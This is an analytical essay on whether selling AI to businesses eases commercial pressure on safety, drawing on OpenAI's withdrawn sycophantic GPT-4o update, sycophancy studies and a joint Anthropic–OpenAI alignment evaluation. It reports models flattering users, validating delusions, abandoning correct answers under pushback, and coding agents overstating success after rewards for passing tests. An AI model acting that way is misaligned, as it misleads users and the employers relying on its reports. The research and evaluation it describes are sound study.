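# Whether selling AI to businesses rather than consumers eases commercial pressure on safety

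## The argument that business customers reduce pressure on safety

Developers of large AI models spend billions of dollars training and running them, and how they earn that money back may influence what they build. Some rely mainly on subscriptions and advertising aimed at the public. Others rely mainly on business revenue, also called enterprise revenue, from companies and software developers that use the models in their own work or build them into products. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a prominent example of the second group. Its leaders argue that relying on business customers makes it easier to build AI safely, because it gives a company little reason to make AI that flatters people or holds their attention. Critics answer that business customers create other pressures, some of which affect more serious matters than flattery.

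The argument starts from two worries about consumer technology, engagement optimization and sycophancy. Engagement optimization means designing or training a product to increase how long or how often people use it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Safety covers more than these two problems. It includes harm to users, such as a chatbot confirming a vulnerable user's false beliefs, and catastrophic risk, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

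### Anthropic's growth and its customers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, its president, founded the company with five other former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, they left partly because they thought OpenAI was emphasizing commercial products at the expense of safety.

Anthropic's revenue grew quickly. Dario Amodei told the Wall Street Journal at Davos in January 2026 that it was, in rounded figures, $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025, according to a transcript Chiang published in *Read With Me*. The $10 billion is a run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year. Anthropic must have taken in less than that during 2025, since its second-quarter revenue was $787 million. A year later, quarterly revenue had passed $11.5 billion, more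 than fourteen times as much, according to PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*.

Businesses supply about four fifths of this revenue. Amodei gave this figure at the DealBook Summit in December 2025, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO* reports, and again on CNBC the following month, according to the episode description in Metacast's *Davos 2026* (2026). Rolfes also put the share at roughly 80%. A CNBC profile, which Stellar Moments' *How Anthropic Turned Safety into a Business Advantage* (2026) summarizes, put it at 85% and compared it with OpenAI, which gets more than 60% of its revenue from consumers. Nobody outside Anthropic could check these percentages at the time. Rolfes spoke before the company filed its prospectus, the document US law requires before a public share sale, and he said that investors still did not know, among other things, its audited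 earnings or how much it depended on its largest customers. The division between business and consumer revenue is also not always clear, since both individuals and companies pay for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

OpenAI also sells to both consumers and businesses, but it leans more toward consumers than Anthropic does. In late 2025 ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, while news accounts put Claude's individual users in the tens of millions, and OpenAI was adding consumer products such as the video generator Sora and a shopping checkout. Yet Kahn also reports that OpenAI claimed more than a million business customers. Figures that both companies showed investors in the summer of 2025 put revenue from the API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model, at $3.1 billion for Anthropic and $2.9 billion for OpenAI.

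### From the customer to the model's behaviour

At Davos, a Wall Street Journal interviewer asked Amodei whether competition had compromised his safety principles. He replied that "it's very hard to fight your own business incentives", and that it is easier to choose a business where you have less need to fight them. Consumer AI, he said, pushes a company to maximize engagement and produce "slop" (low-quality, mass-produced content). He said Anthropic sells businesses things that are directly valuable to them, so it does not have to make money from a billion free users.

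Dario Amodei gave the fullest version of this argument in a June 2026 interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang, transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). He said that founders whose business model conflicts with their values end up either betraying those values or becoming irrelevant. He saw social media and AI video as examples to avoid, because advertising revenue rewards companies for every extra minute of attention. Many of the good uses he hopes for, such as developing new medicines and making energy cheaper, would come through drug companies, research groups and other enterprises. He claimed that selling to businesses makes hard choices much less frequent, but not that it eliminates the conflicts.

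These remarks rest on a causal chain with three steps. A company's source of revenue determines which numbers its managers watch. Those numbers guide how the company trains its models and designs its products, which in turn shapes how the models behave.

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, the post in which the company promised to keep advertising out of Claude, argues that even ads kept separate from the model's answers would give the company a motive to increase how much time people spend with Claude and how often they return. Neither measure tracks usefulness well, because the most helpful conversation may be a short one that settles the matter. The post adds that such motives tend to spread as they become part of revenue targets and product development.

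A company that sells AI to businesses can measure success by something other than engagement. An employer who pays for a programming assistant wants code that runs and gains nothing when staff chat with the assistant for longer. Amodei told the DealBook audience that enterprises care less about viral features than about reliable systems, and PYMNTS adds that their need for continuity, regulatory compliance and steady service influences Anthropic's model updates and design decisions. Kate Jensen, who heads Anthropic's business in the Americas, told Kahn that what matters is whether the model does what the customer asked. Sameer Dholakia, an investor at Bessemer Ventures, observed in the CNBC profile that business customers do not drop a supplier as readily as consumers do. That ought to make a seller worry less about winning them back each day.

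Commercial measures enter training through feedback. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring outputs and penalizes it for low-scoring ones. Scoring answers partly on whether users liked them favours answers that please, while scoring programs on whether they pass their tests favours working programs. The effect of the customer base is clearer in product design. Anthropic does not make models that generate images or video. Amodei explained at Davos that business customers hardly ask for them, except perhaps for slides, and that Anthropic could license such a model if it ever needed one. A company that depended on consumer attention would have found that decision much harder.

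There is less evidence that the finished models behave differently. TeamDay's *Dario Amodei on AI's 'Cone of Uncertainty' Problem* quotes Amodei at DealBook as finding it "surprising how different the personality and capabilities of the models are" when a company builds for businesses instead of consumers. This is his impression of a product his company sells, with no measurement to support it. Anthropic's post on advertising also concedes that researchers are still working out how models turn the goals that developers set into specific behaviour. When Amodei listed troubling results from Anthropic's tests for the Wall Street Journal, he included sycophancy and said that all of the models show it. Anthropic, which gets four fifths of its revenue from businesses, therefore still had a flattering model to correct, so the argument can only be about how strongly a company's income pushes its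 models towards flattery.

It is doubtful that Anthropic chose its customers for the sake of its values. When Chang asked him directly, Amodei described deliberately choosing a business compatible with the company's aims. But six months earlier he had told Kahn that at the start "we didn't have any idea about how we would make money". Daniela Amodei's explanation in the CNBC profile is partly commercial. She said that a company preoccupied with reliability suited business buyers, and that the founders expected a large market for AI that could do demanding office work. Selling to businesses creates the same incentives whatever led a company to choose them. But if profit was a large part of the reason for choosing businesses, it could also be a reason to pursue consumers later.

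### Who pays, how they pay and who uses the model

When Amodei contrasts "enterprise" with "consumer", he combines three facts about a sale: who pays, how they pay and who uses the model. These often go together but don't have to, and each creates different incentives.

| Arrangement | Who pays | How they pay | Who uses the model | What extra use brings the seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free chatbot with advertising | Advertisers | For advertisements | The public | More advertising income |
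| Personal subscription | An individual | Flat monthly fee | The same individual | Higher costs, but perhaps a renewal |
| Company subscription | An employer | Flat fee per employee | Staff | Higher costs, but perhaps a renewal |
| API, for internal work | A company | Metered billing | Staff or automated software | More income |
| API, inside a consumer product | A company | Metered billing | The public | More income |

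Amodei's complaint about minutes of attention applies much less to fixed monthly subscriptions than to advertising, because each extra hour a subscriber spends uses computing power and brings the seller no extra revenue. Kahn reports that in mid-2025 Anthropic reduced the number of requests its subscribers could make at a given price, which a company trying to keep people online would be unlikely to do. A subscription seller still needs customers to renew, and an agreeable model may help with that, so a weaker incentive to flatter users remains. The argument therefore depends mostly on the absence of advertising, an advantage that a consumer company could share if it relied on subscriptions alone.

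Metered billing, which charges for each token (a unit of text, about a short word long) a customer uses, gives the seller a reason to want more use even when every customer is a business. Rolfes describes the effect on Anthropic's income as customers deploy more agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as file editors), which use more tokens per task as the number of steps rises. The business buyer has a reason to resist using more because it pays the bill. Advertising also rewards volume, but users of a free service funded by it pay nothing for another hour, so they lack that reason to resist.

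The last row of the table is a problem for Anthropic's argument. Suppose a start-up builds a companionship app on a model that it rents through an API. Its payments count as business revenue, yet its own income may depend on how long lonely people stay in conversation. The model's developer also earns more when they stay longer, so it faces the pressure that Amodei hoped to avoid. Anthropic says that most individual users of Claude come for work, and according to CEOInterviews' *Daniela Amodei on product strategy*, she describes its consumer product as a tool for productive activities, not entertainment. Those statements cover only Anthropic's own app, and the share of revenue that comes from businesses doesn't show how other companies use the model in theirs.

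### A narrow claim and a broad claim

The argument has a narrow version and a much stronger, broad one. The narrow version is that a company with mostly business revenue has less reason to build AI that flatters people or captures their attention. The broad version is that such a company faces less commercial pressure on safety as a whole, including on costly precautions against catastrophe such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, delaying its release, and restricting who may use it.

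Amodei tends to answer broad questions by supporting the narrow claim. When the Wall Street Journal's interviewer asked about competition in general, including competition with China, he talked about engagement, slop and advertising. Later in the interview he did connect consumer products to competition, saying that Google and OpenAI are in a fight over consumers that is existential for both, and that staying out of such a "death race" had let Anthropic think more carefully. If competition for consumers is what makes companies rush, a company that doesn't compete for them can take its time.

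That link depends on how fiercely companies compete for business customers. Chang pointed out that a developer can switch from Claude to ChatGPT or Gemini, Google's model, in an afternoon. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could not count on customers staying, and said that the quality of the model matters most. At DealBook, in TeamDay's account, he had put more emphasis on how hard it is to switch, since customers adapt their instructions to one model and grow used to its personality. If business customers rarely switch, a developer can more easily hold a model back for another month of testing. If they leave as soon as a rival pulls ahead, it faces a race much like the one for consumers, except that companies compete on programming performance rather than for attention.

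Anthropic's history shows that such a race exists. Bloomberg Businessweek recounts how, in mid-February 2025, senior members of the safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was days from release, could help someone create bioweapons unless the right safeguards were in place. The company was rushing to keep up with competitors. The warning had nothing to do with flattery or advertising, and having business customers did not make it less urgent. A year later, Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026) reported that Amodei had admitted that balancing safety against commercial pressure was difficult.

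Proponents can reply that Anthropic has given up money for safety. Amodei told Chang that the company had cut off access to its models in China at a cost of several hundred million dollars, when that was a significant fraction of its revenue. He also said that withholding Mythos, a model that had found 271 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, from public release had hurt Anthropic commercially. Both accounts come from Amodei, who made the decisions, and he put no figure on the loss from Mythos. If accurate, they are evidence that Anthropic's leaders sometimes resist commercial pressure, but poor evidence that its business model reduces that pressure, since the safer choice cost the company money in each case.

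### The "race to the top"

Anthropic also makes a more ambitious argument than the one about incentives. Its leaders say that business customers reward the company for being careful, as well as leaving it free to be, and that competitors must then follow. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top".

Daniela Amodei of Anthropic made this argument at a WIRED event in December 2025. She said that no business had ever asked her for a less safe product, according to the transcript, WIRED's *Teaching AI to Think Responsibly* (2025). She said customers choose Claude mostly because the models are good, and after that because of the company's commitment to safety. She compared Anthropic's publication of its models' failures to a carmaker's crash tests. She also argued that once companies have built their daily work around a product that invents fewer facts and produces less harmful content, they have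 no reason to accept a rival that does worse. WIRED's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* quotes her as saying that Anthropic therefore sets "minimum safety standards just by what we're putting into the economy".

Her brother uses the phrase for a process that doesn't depend on customers. He told Chang that careful companies inspire one another, as when Google's researchers take up a line of safety work that Anthropic began, and shame the rest into grudgingly adopting the same standards to avoid looking bad. Reputation could have that effect on a company whatever its source of revenue. Only Daniela Amodei's version, in which buyers enforce the standards, makes business revenue part of the explanation.

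Some outside testimony supports her. Nick Johnston, who leads technology partnerships at the software company Salesforce, told Kahn that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it towards a closer relationship with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its competitors. Johnston is not neutral, since Salesforce is a business partner, but Kahn, a journalist, adds that public benchmarks of safety from independent organizations support the customers' impression. But price also matters to buyers. Rob Thomas, IBM's chief commercial officer, said that a programming tool IBM built partly on Claude would probably have missed its price target had it used Claude alone, and Kahn expects buyers to become less willing to pay extra as the gap between rival models narrows.

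Daniela Amodei's crash-test comparison also does not address harm to people other than the buyer. The crash tests she described protect the people inside the car, who include the buyer. A bank that buys an AI model will likewise pay to avoid invented facts and leaked secrets, because the bank suffers when they occur. If the same model helps a stranger build a weapon, the harm falls mostly on people who never bought anything. The public may still get some protection as a by-product, because a model that resists manipulation by malicious users is less likely to reveal either the bank's data or dangerous knowledge. But where a protection is of no use to the buyer, and especially where it slows the product down, the market gives a developer little reason to provide it. Customers don't ask for a less safe product, but they may ask for changes that make it riskier, such as fewer interruptions or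 an earlier release.

### Four pressures that business customers bring

Critics of Anthropic's argument say that business customers create four commercial pressures on safety. Businesses save the most labour when agents work for long stretches without a person checking each step, so a developer has a commercial reason to give its models more autonomy than it can yet supervise well. Companies with legitimate work in sensitive fields, such as computer security, lose time and money when a model refuses a request, so they press for fewer refusals, including fewer of those that protect the public. A few very large buyers can supply so much of a developer's income that it struggles to turn down their requests. Business customers also compare how well models do their work and can switch to a better one, so a developer that delays a release for further safety testing risks losing them to a rival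 that did not wait.

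## OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 and tests of flattery in rival models

Anthropic's argument should be easiest to confirm on flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people so heavily. The company published two accounts of what went wrong, and journalists later learned from its staff how far usage figures had influenced the release. Researchers have also tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers for flattery, and the results give some idea of whether a company paid mainly by businesses does better.

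### What the update changed and what the tests missed

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes one user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". Some of the effects were more serious. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of its two accounts, that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions.

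During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer on several measures, which it calls reward signals. They cover whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Engineers also changed how the model handled users' feedback and its memory of earlier conversations, and trained it on fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI concluded that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

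As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer two points above the honest one. If the main signal carries 80% of the weight and user ratings 20%, the honest answer wins by 0.8 to 0.4. If the split shifts to 60% and 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.8 to 0.6, and training begins to teach flattery although nobody chose that result.

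OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A click records whether an answer pleased someone at that moment, but not whether they still thought well of the advice a month later.

OpenAI runs four kinds of check before it releases an update. Staff test the model on fixed sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming. Experienced testers talk to it and judge its behavior. Safety evaluations look mostly at whether a malicious user could obtain harmful help. In an A/B test, a small number of real users try the new version, and the company compares their ratings and usage with other people's. The fixed questions revealed no problem with the GPT-4o update, and users in the A/B test liked it. The safety evaluations focused on malicious users, but flattery harms people who ask in good faith. OpenAI had researchers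 studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but its release checks included no test for sycophancy.

Only some human testers noticed a problem, reporting that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, which helps explain why a few testers' concerns had little influence. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision.

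By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. The Algorithmic Bridge, another newsletter, published the changes. The old prompt had told the model to match "the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking", and the new one told it to be direct and to avoid baseless flattery. OpenAI's instructions, like the ratings, had therefore been pushing the model towards flattery. On Monday the company began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

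### How usage figures influenced the decision

OpenAI said that users liked the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company was also watching how often people came back. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told them that OpenAI had hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023 to track use by the hour, day, week and month. The decision was controversial at a company that had until then judged its work by how impressive its research was. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure for the product team.

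Engineers built many candidates for the April update and narrowed them to a handful by their scores on intelligence and safety. One version, known inside the company as HH, stood out in the A/B test. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate people in extravagant language. OpenAI gave more weight to the usage figures and released HH.

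OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong said that the company tracks whether users return because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful. That is often true, but flattery also raises the return rate, and a manager can't tell from the rate alone whether usefulness or flattery raised it.

According to a Wall Street Journal article reposted in Low (2025), *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, OpenAI had been training GPT-4o on its users' preferences long before April. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed people two answers and asked which they liked better, and the company turned their choices into a training signal. Early versions that relied heavily on this signal showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors choose between two models' answers. One person who worked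 on the model called the rise in daily users a "wow" bump. Some employees had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them for later updates.

This complicates OpenAI's explanation. If the Journal's sources are right, the thumbs-up data in April was one more user signal in a model that already had many, and withdrawing a single update would not have removed the cause. The rollback also suggests this. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, called GG, although Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. The company did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding, so abilities that business customers pay for were a reason to keep a flattering model.

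GG remained the default through the spring and summer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. How much the chatbot contributed is disputed. OpenAI says it is not yet clear whether those people would have fallen ill anyway, while some clinicians say constant validation can make delusions worse.

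### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy and deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good, and to add sycophancy tests to its release checks. It also limited the influence of user feedback on training. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, so a company that depends on consumers can evidently make its model less flattering. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

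Many customers complained that GPT-5 was cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In the spring OpenAI had declared a "code orange", an internal emergency, over sycophancy. In October it declared another over competition. Turley told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and a memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. In December, after Google's newest model had overtaken OpenAI's on LM Arena, Altman asked for "better use of user signals" in ChatGPT. Low reports that Altman believed the company had by then dealt with the worst effects of that approach. OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, when, according to Fortune (2026), only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it each day, so disappointing them would no longer cost the company much.

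OpenAI did this before it sold any advertising in ChatGPT. The commercial pressure came from competition for users and the need to turn a very large audience into paying customers.

### Why training on preferences teaches agreement

When OpenAI withdrew the update, experts told Fortune (2025) that flattery was a problem for the whole industry and had no easy fix. Researchers at Anthropic had reached a similar view eighteen months earlier in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested two versions of Claude, two OpenAI models and one from Meta. All five gave warmer feedback on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to a correct answer, the assistants often apologized and sometimes switched to a wrong one.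 Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

To find out why, the researchers studied 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset that Anthropic had collected to train its assistants. Human raters had marked the better answer in each pair. The researchers described every pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to what the user believed, and fitted a statistical model of the raters' choices:

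P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they have it equally. Each α measures how much that feature attracts raters, and the logistic function σ turns the sum into a probability. The model correctly predicted 71% of choices that were not used to fit it. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of raters' choices. No single feature moved the probability by more than about six percentage points, and raters also valued truthfulness. But when agreement decides a rater's choice, a developer that trains an AI on thousands of such choices rewards it.

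Developers usually train a second model, called a preference model, to predict how people would rate an answer, so that people don't have to rate every answer during training. Sharma and colleagues tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions, each paired with a plain correction and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user's error. The model scored the agreeable answer higher 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained the error usually scored higher than the agreeable answer, but for the most difficult misconceptions the agreeable answer still scored higher in almost half of cases.

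User ratings are only part of the cause. Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, and optimizing answers against its preference model increased some kinds of flattery and reduced others. Still, the finding weakens the claim that flattery comes from selling to consumers. Anthropic was a small company in 2023, and its raters were hired workers who had no reason to come back to Claude the next day. Training on human judgement can teach flattery whether a company sells to businesses or consumers. A consumer business adds a huge number of ratings from the people the answers please, as well as managers who see daily usage rise.

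Those people do seem to like being flattered. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, participants read about a quarrel in which Reddit users had blamed the narrator, then read an AI answer that either sided with the narrator or did not. In the other, participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's conduct as either justified or unjustified.

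Participants whose AI agreed with them felt more in the right, by about two points on a seven-point scale in the reading experiment and one point in the live conversations. They were also less willing to apologize or make amends. Yet they rated the agreeable answers 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and reported being 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They did not seem to notice the bias, and called the agreeable model objective or fair about as often as other participants did the critical one. If users cannot detect flattery, they are unlikely to leave a company because of it.

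The comparison somewhat exaggerates the appeal of flattery, because the alternative was an adviser instructed to find the user at fault. A balanced adviser might have done better. The researchers also asked people whether they would return instead of observing whether they did. But daily visits did rise during OpenAI's test of HH, which is consistent with what these participants said.

### Whether Claude flatters less

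Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in early summer 2025 and published the results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic tested for sycophancy, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other things. Anthropic used simulated situations and switched off some of the models' usual external safeguards.

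Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly overall, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to help with misuse. The Claude models were more cautious, but they were also regularly sycophantic and sometimes confirmed users' delusions. Anthropic took part in the tests, so this finding about Claude is hard to dismiss as a rival's criticism. The researchers warned that the science of such evaluations is far from mature. OpenAI (2025) added that GPT-5, released too late for the tests, had improved substantially on sycophancy.

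The good result for o3 contrasts with GPT-4o's behaviour, although both models came from the same company with the same mix of revenue. OpenAI built o3 to reason through difficult problems step by step, and the Journal reported that such models suited some kinds of demanding work better than everyday requests. GPT-4o had learned heavily from users' choices between pairs of answers. The difference fits the part of Anthropic's argument that training goals shape behaviour, but it does not fit a simple rule that a developer's revenue determines how much all its models flatter.

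Cheng and colleagues gave eleven models 3,027 requests for personal advice and more than 6,000 statements about problematic actions, such as deceiving someone or neglecting one's health. Another model judged whether each answer explicitly approved of what the user had done, explicitly disapproved, or did neither. Their main measure is the share of approvals among answers that either approved or disapproved. On personal advice, the models' share was 87% on average, compared with 39% for human advisers.

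The table gives Cheng and colleagues' results for the four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They report approvals as a share of clear verdicts. The other two columns show the same approvals as a share of all of a model's answers.

| Model | Personal advice: share of clear verdicts | Personal advice: share of all answers | Problematic actions: share of clear verdicts | Problematic actions: share of all answers |
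|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 78.5% | 18.3% | 28.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 91.3% | 19.4% | 67.4% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 90.9% | 39.3% | 56.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | 79.6% | 27.6% | 25.3% | 9.1% |

On the researchers' own measure, Claude flatters less than either OpenAI model, and by a wide margin when the action is problematic. It still approved twice as often as human advisers on personal advice. The comparison also depends heavily on the measure used. GPT-5 gave no clear verdict on 92% of the problematic actions, so its 56.6% score rests on only 502 answers. Counting every answer, Claude approved of problematic actions more often than GPT-5 did. Claude was clearly better at objecting, disapproving in 19% of its answers about these actions, against 3% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4o.

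A neutral answer to a harmful plan may encourage the user, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that it can amount to tacit approval. They left neutral answers out of the main measure because their human annotators often disagreed about which ones were tacitly approving. Claude's advantage therefore depends partly on whether one prefers a model that objects to a bad plan or one that avoids endorsing it.

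Google's result fits poorly with an explanation based on revenue. Google earns most of its money from advertising, the business that Amodei holds responsible for the worst incentives, yet Gemini scored close to Claude on both sets of questions and objected to problematic actions more often, in 27% of its answers. Two models from the French company Mistral also differed from each other, approving of problematic actions in 24% and 40% of their clear verdicts. With this much variation within one company, four commercial models cannot show whether differences between companies' models come from the customers they serve.

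Cheng and colleagues ran the tests between March and August 2025, and all three companies have since replaced the models in the table. The version of GPT-4o they tested was from November 2024, before the update that users rejected. They accessed it through OpenAI's API, so a model of the kind businesses pay to use was already flattering people.

Even a consistent lead for Claude across several generations could have causes other than Anthropic's sales to businesses. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, when it had hardly any customers. Its researchers' early concern about the problem may explain more than its business model does. A better test would follow one developer as its revenue changed, or compare the versions of a model that it trains for consumers and for businesses. The record of OpenAI's decisions in April 2025 is closer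 to such a test than any ranking of models, because employees there described how the company gave return rates more weight than a warning about flattery.

In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI had a companionship app as a business customer. It sold access to its model through an API to Replika, which lets people create chatbot friends. Many users fell in love with their chatbots. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, thought it was risky to let Replika use the model, while some of her colleagues argued that adults should be free to choose. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content.

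### Flattery in work products

AI assistants used at work can also flatter. Sharma and colleagues found that assistants judged a mathematical solution more kindly when the user claimed to have written it. A programmer who asks for a review of her own code is in much the same position, and an assistant that praises a faulty design or drops a correct objection when she disagrees could lose her employer days of work. Cheng and colleagues studied flattery in personal advice, so their figures don't measure how often this happens in programming.

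Automatic tests provide some protection against flattery, because a pleasant message can't make a failing program pass. But they don't check a coding agent's report of what it has done. If people score those reports, they may prefer a confident claim of success to an honest list of what remains broken. An agent can also overstate its success for reasons unrelated to pleasing people, for instance because its training rewarded passing the tests even where they missed part of the task. Selling to businesses rather than consumers would not remove that cause.

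Employers have a stronger reason than chatbot users to detect such errors, because failed work harms their business. But employers don't always rate the answers themselves. If a developer collects ratings from their staff, it learns what pleases the staff, who may be glad to hear that the code is finished, while the employer finds out later that it isn't.

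## Advertising in ChatGPT and Anthropic's promise not to sell it

OpenAI did not yet sell advertising in ChatGPT when it released its flattering update in April 2025. In January 2026 it announced that it would start, and soon afterwards Anthropic promised to keep advertising out of Claude. Both companies published their reasons. In his argument, Dario Amodei blames advertising more than any other feature of consumer technology.

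### OpenAI's plan

Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, set out a plan to show ads in ChatGPT in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, published on 16 January 2026. Adults in the United States would see ads if they used the free version or Go, a subscription costing $8 a month. The more expensive subscriptions and the versions for companies would have none. Simo's reason was that income from ads would let more people use ChatGPT with fewer limits or without paying.

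Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier called advertising of this kind a "last resort", according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI губи над 10 млрд. долара за тримесечие въпреки рекордните приходи*, a Bulgarian article on the company's finances. Simo wrote that OpenAI would label the ads and place them below the answer, and that advertisers would neither influence ChatGPT's answers nor see users' conversations. Users could switch off personalization. OpenAI would not show ads to people it believed to be under 18, or near subjects such as health, mental health and politics. She also wrote that "we do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT".

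### Anthropic's reasons for refusing

Anthropic first argued that users of search engines expect paid results and learn to filter them out, whereas conversations with an assistant are open-ended and people reveal more in them than they would type into a search box. It had analysed conversations with Claude and found that "an appreciable portion" concerned sensitive or deeply personal matters, though it gave no figure.

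Its main example was a user who mentions sleeping badly. An assistant with nothing to sell would explore stress, habits and surroundings, depending on what seemed most likely to help. An assistant funded by advertising would also consider whether the conversation offers a chance to sell something. Both might recommend the same thing, but the user could not tell whether the advice had a commercial motive.

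OpenAI's rules exclude the simplest form of this example by keeping ads out of the answers and away from health topics. Anthropic's objection that even separate ads reward a company for longer and more frequent use still applies if OpenAI follows those rules. Simo promised not to optimize for time spent, but she did not mention how often people return, the measure OpenAI's managers had followed when they chose the flattering version of GPT-4o.

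Anthropic accepted that some kinds of advertising are better than others, and that ads users choose to see might avoid some of the problems. It still refused all advertising because it expected advertising incentives to spread within a company. It cited the history of ad-supported products to support this but didn't name any. It also said that an incentive to sell could affect a model's behaviour unpredictably.

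Anthropic then paid for advertising to publicize its refusal to sell ads. The Decoder's *Anthropic pledges to keep Claude ad-free* describes a series of videos mocking ads in ChatGPT, and EMARKETER's *Anthropic bets on trust over ads in AI chat* reports a Super Bowl campaign that implicitly contrasted Claude with rivals that carry ads. Most Super Bowl viewers are ordinary consumers. Anthropic evidently wanted them as customers too, partly because, as it later told investors, people who like Claude often bring it to their employers.

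### The launch and a resignation

OpenAI began its test on 9 February. Its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) did not name Anthropic but answered the same objections. It repeated that ads would not influence answers, and argued that they would help fund the expensive infrastructure needed to serve hundreds of millions of people. Users who disliked ads could buy a more expensive subscription, or stay on the free version without ads and accept fewer messages a day.

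Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned that month over the decision. According to The New Republic, she argued that the company risked repeating the social media model, in which companies optimize for engagement. OpenAI had promised in writing not to do this. Its conduct since February gives some indication of whether her prediction was right.

### ChatGPT's advertising by November 2026

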